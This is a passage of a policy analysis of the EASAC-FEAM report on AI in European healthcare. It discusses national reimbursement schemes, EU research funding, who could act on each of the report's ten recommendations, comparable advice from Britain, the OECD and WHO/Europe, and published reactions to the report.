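Project grants can pay for a pilot but not for a hospital's recurring licence fees. Carnall Farrar's *Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes in its summary of a study for the Commission that each country still decides what its health system pays for. HealthAI found that, of the four large EU states it examined, only Germany and France have structured ways to pay for digital health products.

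Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe health apps from an official list, and the statutory insurers have to pay for them. A manufacturer that can't yet prove a benefit can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while it runs a study. The manufacturer largely sets its own price during the first year and then negotiates with the insurers. The insurers dislike this arrangement because, on average, first-year prices have been more than twice the negotiated ones.

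France followed in 2023 with a year of early payment for digital products that treat patients or monitor them at home. For treatment products, the state pays a flat rate of up to €780 per patient. France could learn from Germany's experience with free pricing, and that is a reason not to harmonise payment too early. Smaller countries have also experimented. Belgium, for example, sorts health apps into three levels and reimburses only those in the top one.

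The lung program probably would not qualify in Germany or France, because both routes are for products that patients use themselves or that monitor them at home. Only radiologists use the lung program, so the hospital has to pay for it from its ordinary budget.

A hospital may not buy a program that saves money overall if the hospital pays for it and the insurer gets the savings. Suppose the program costs €80,000 a year and the hospital does 16,000 scans, or €5 per scan. Finding cancers earlier saves the insurer €120,000 a year in treatment. The health system gains €40,000, but a hospital that gets a fixed amount per patient loses €80,000. The insurer could pay the hospital €5 extra per scan and still save €40,000. But it would then have to check that the hospital doesn't order unnecessary scans and that the program does save €120,000.

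HealthAI's proposal to harmonise the payment rules is hard to reconcile with the EU treaty, which makes member states responsible for organising and funding health care. A more realistic aim is a common evidence file, which the manufacturer would prepare once and each country would then assess using its own prices. This would help small companies most, because they can't afford a separate study for every insurer.

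### Research that the EU already funds

The ninth recommendation lists six research priorities, from transparency to long-term effects on health systems. They cover most of the field, and the academies don't rank them.

Much of this work already has funding. The European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research (ERC, 2026), reviewed 238 of its projects that use AI in health. The earliest were funded under the research programme that began in 2007. Together, the projects have a budget of €450 million, an average of about €1.9 million each. The ERC argues that such projects can help make medical AI safe, trustworthy and consistent with EU rules.

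However, the ERC isn't well suited to closing the largest gap. It chooses projects for their scientific quality and sets no topics in advance, so policymakers can't use it to fund a list of priorities. Its grants are also small compared with the cost of a large trial. Even at a hypothetical €50 per participant, a trial with 100,000 people would cost €5 million, more than two and a half average grants. The MASAI trial, which was that large, got its money from Swedish public funds and a Swedish cancer charity.

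Of the academies' six topics, clinical validation and long-term effects probably need public money most. Manufacturers have a reason to pay for studies of accuracy, which they need for the CE mark, but much less reason to find out whether patients live longer or whether doctors lose skills over ten years. The Commission could fund studies of these outcomes through the health calls of its main research programme, which specify topics, unlike the ERC's grants.

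### Who could carry out each recommendation

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Existing route | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation | EU legislators, national assessment bodies, insurers | MDR, joint EU assessments | A duty to show net benefit |
| 2. Guidelines | Commission, with national experts | COMPASS-AI | Minimum evidence for each type of tool |
| 3. Wider ethics | Ethics councils, public buyers | 2019 ethics guidelines, procurement law | A test that buyers can apply |
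| 4. Practical obstacles | Governments, hospitals | Screening centres, imaging pilots | Money to connect and maintain systems |
| 5. Learning health system | Hospitals, manufacturers | EHDS, national data platforms | Staff to check and correct records |
| 6. Data sharing | National data authorities | EHDS | A reward for hospitals beyond their costs |
| 7. Training | Universities, employers | EU call for AI skills | Paid time for staff to attend |
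| 8. Public trust | EU or national legislators, hospitals | AI Act, GDPR, some national laws | A general right to know that AI was used |
| 9. Research | Commission, national funders | EU research programme, ERC | Funding for large trials |
| 10. Oversight | National authorities, notified bodies | MDR, AI Act | Independent auditors and a budget for them |

Five of these gaps (4 to 7 and 9) are mainly about money or staff, and governments could start to close them without new laws. The EU's €7.8 million for training, for instance, comes to about €4 for each of the EU's roughly 1.8 million doctors, before counting nurses. It can pay for course design, but employers have to pay for the hours staff spend attending. Recommendations 1 and 8 require legislation. Countries can act on recommendation 8 without waiting for the EU, as Italy did by giving patients a right to know.

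### Advice from Britain, the OECD and WHO/Europe

Britain's national commission on medical AI published its recommendations in the same month as the academies. Both want safe AI to reach patients, but the commission emphasises faster access with "proportionate safeguards", while the academies emphasise proof of benefit. "Proportionate" suggests lighter checks for less dangerous tools, a distinction the academies' first recommendation doesn't make.

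The British advice also has a clearer route into practice because it goes to a single regulator, the MHRA, which is already preparing new rules. In England, the state also runs the health service that would buy most of the products, whereas no EU institution both regulates such products and runs a health service.

The OECD is more specific than the academies about health data. Both want common standards and strong privacy, but the OECD ties them to a faster roll-out of the EHDS with a clear governance model. It also favours federated access, partly to protect intellectual property, which EASAC's launch notice doesn't mention. Hospitals and companies may be more willing to share data if they don't have to hand over copies. The OECD's call to improve the quality and representativeness of health data resembles Martí-Bonmatí's demand at the launch.

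WHO/Europe has three priorities for EU countries: preparing the workforce, involving the public and setting up centres of excellence. The academies also want the first two. The proposal for centres is more specific about who should do local testing than any of the academies' ten recommendations, and a country could start by giving that job to a university hospital that already does it. The academies go further on evaluation, which they would make compulsory and extend to cost-effectiveness. They also include environmental impact and future generations, which aren't among WHO/Europe's priorities.

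The agreement among these advisers is weaker evidence that the measures make sense than it appears, because they aren't fully independent of one another. WHO/Europe wrote its EU report under a funding agreement with the Commission. The Commission's health department also works closely with the OECD on scaling up medical AI, according to the Commission web page *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*. EASAC gets most of its money from its member academies, so its support is somewhat stronger evidence, though its experts probably read the same studies as the other advisers.

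### How people have reacted to the report

Published reactions are few, and most of the news coverage is Spanish. Europa Press reported on the recommendations the day after the launch, with "strict human oversight" in its headline. Six weeks later, Redacción Médica's headline focused on the risk of care "deserts". The report's ten broad recommendations leave journalists a lot of room to choose their own main point. The Europa Press article relies on members of the working group, so it helps explain what they meant but isn't an independent assessment.

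The academies have also publicised the report themselves. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, an EASAC member, describes it in *Can We Entrust our Health to Artificial Intelligence?* as a discussion of responsible AI use. FEAM's executive director posted a notice on the Commission's Health Policy Platform in August to invite people to the launch, so the notice is not a sign of official interest (Abboud, 2026, *Launch event of the EASAC-FEAM report AI in European Healthcare*).

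Neither the Commission nor any large association of manufacturers, hospitals or patients appears to have published a formal response by early December 2026. Commission officials and hospital and patient representatives discussed the report on the launch panels, but that doesn't mean they endorse it.

The report should also not be credited with the EU's recent decisions. The Apply AI Strategy, the proposed revision of the MDR and the Digital Omnibus all came before it. The Commission's plan for an AI blueprint appeared five weeks after the report's launch, but von der Leyen had already made healthcare a priority sector two weeks before the launch. The report's influence would be clearer if the blueprint cited the academies for a specific demand that the Commission had not made before, such as compulsory evaluation of net benefit.
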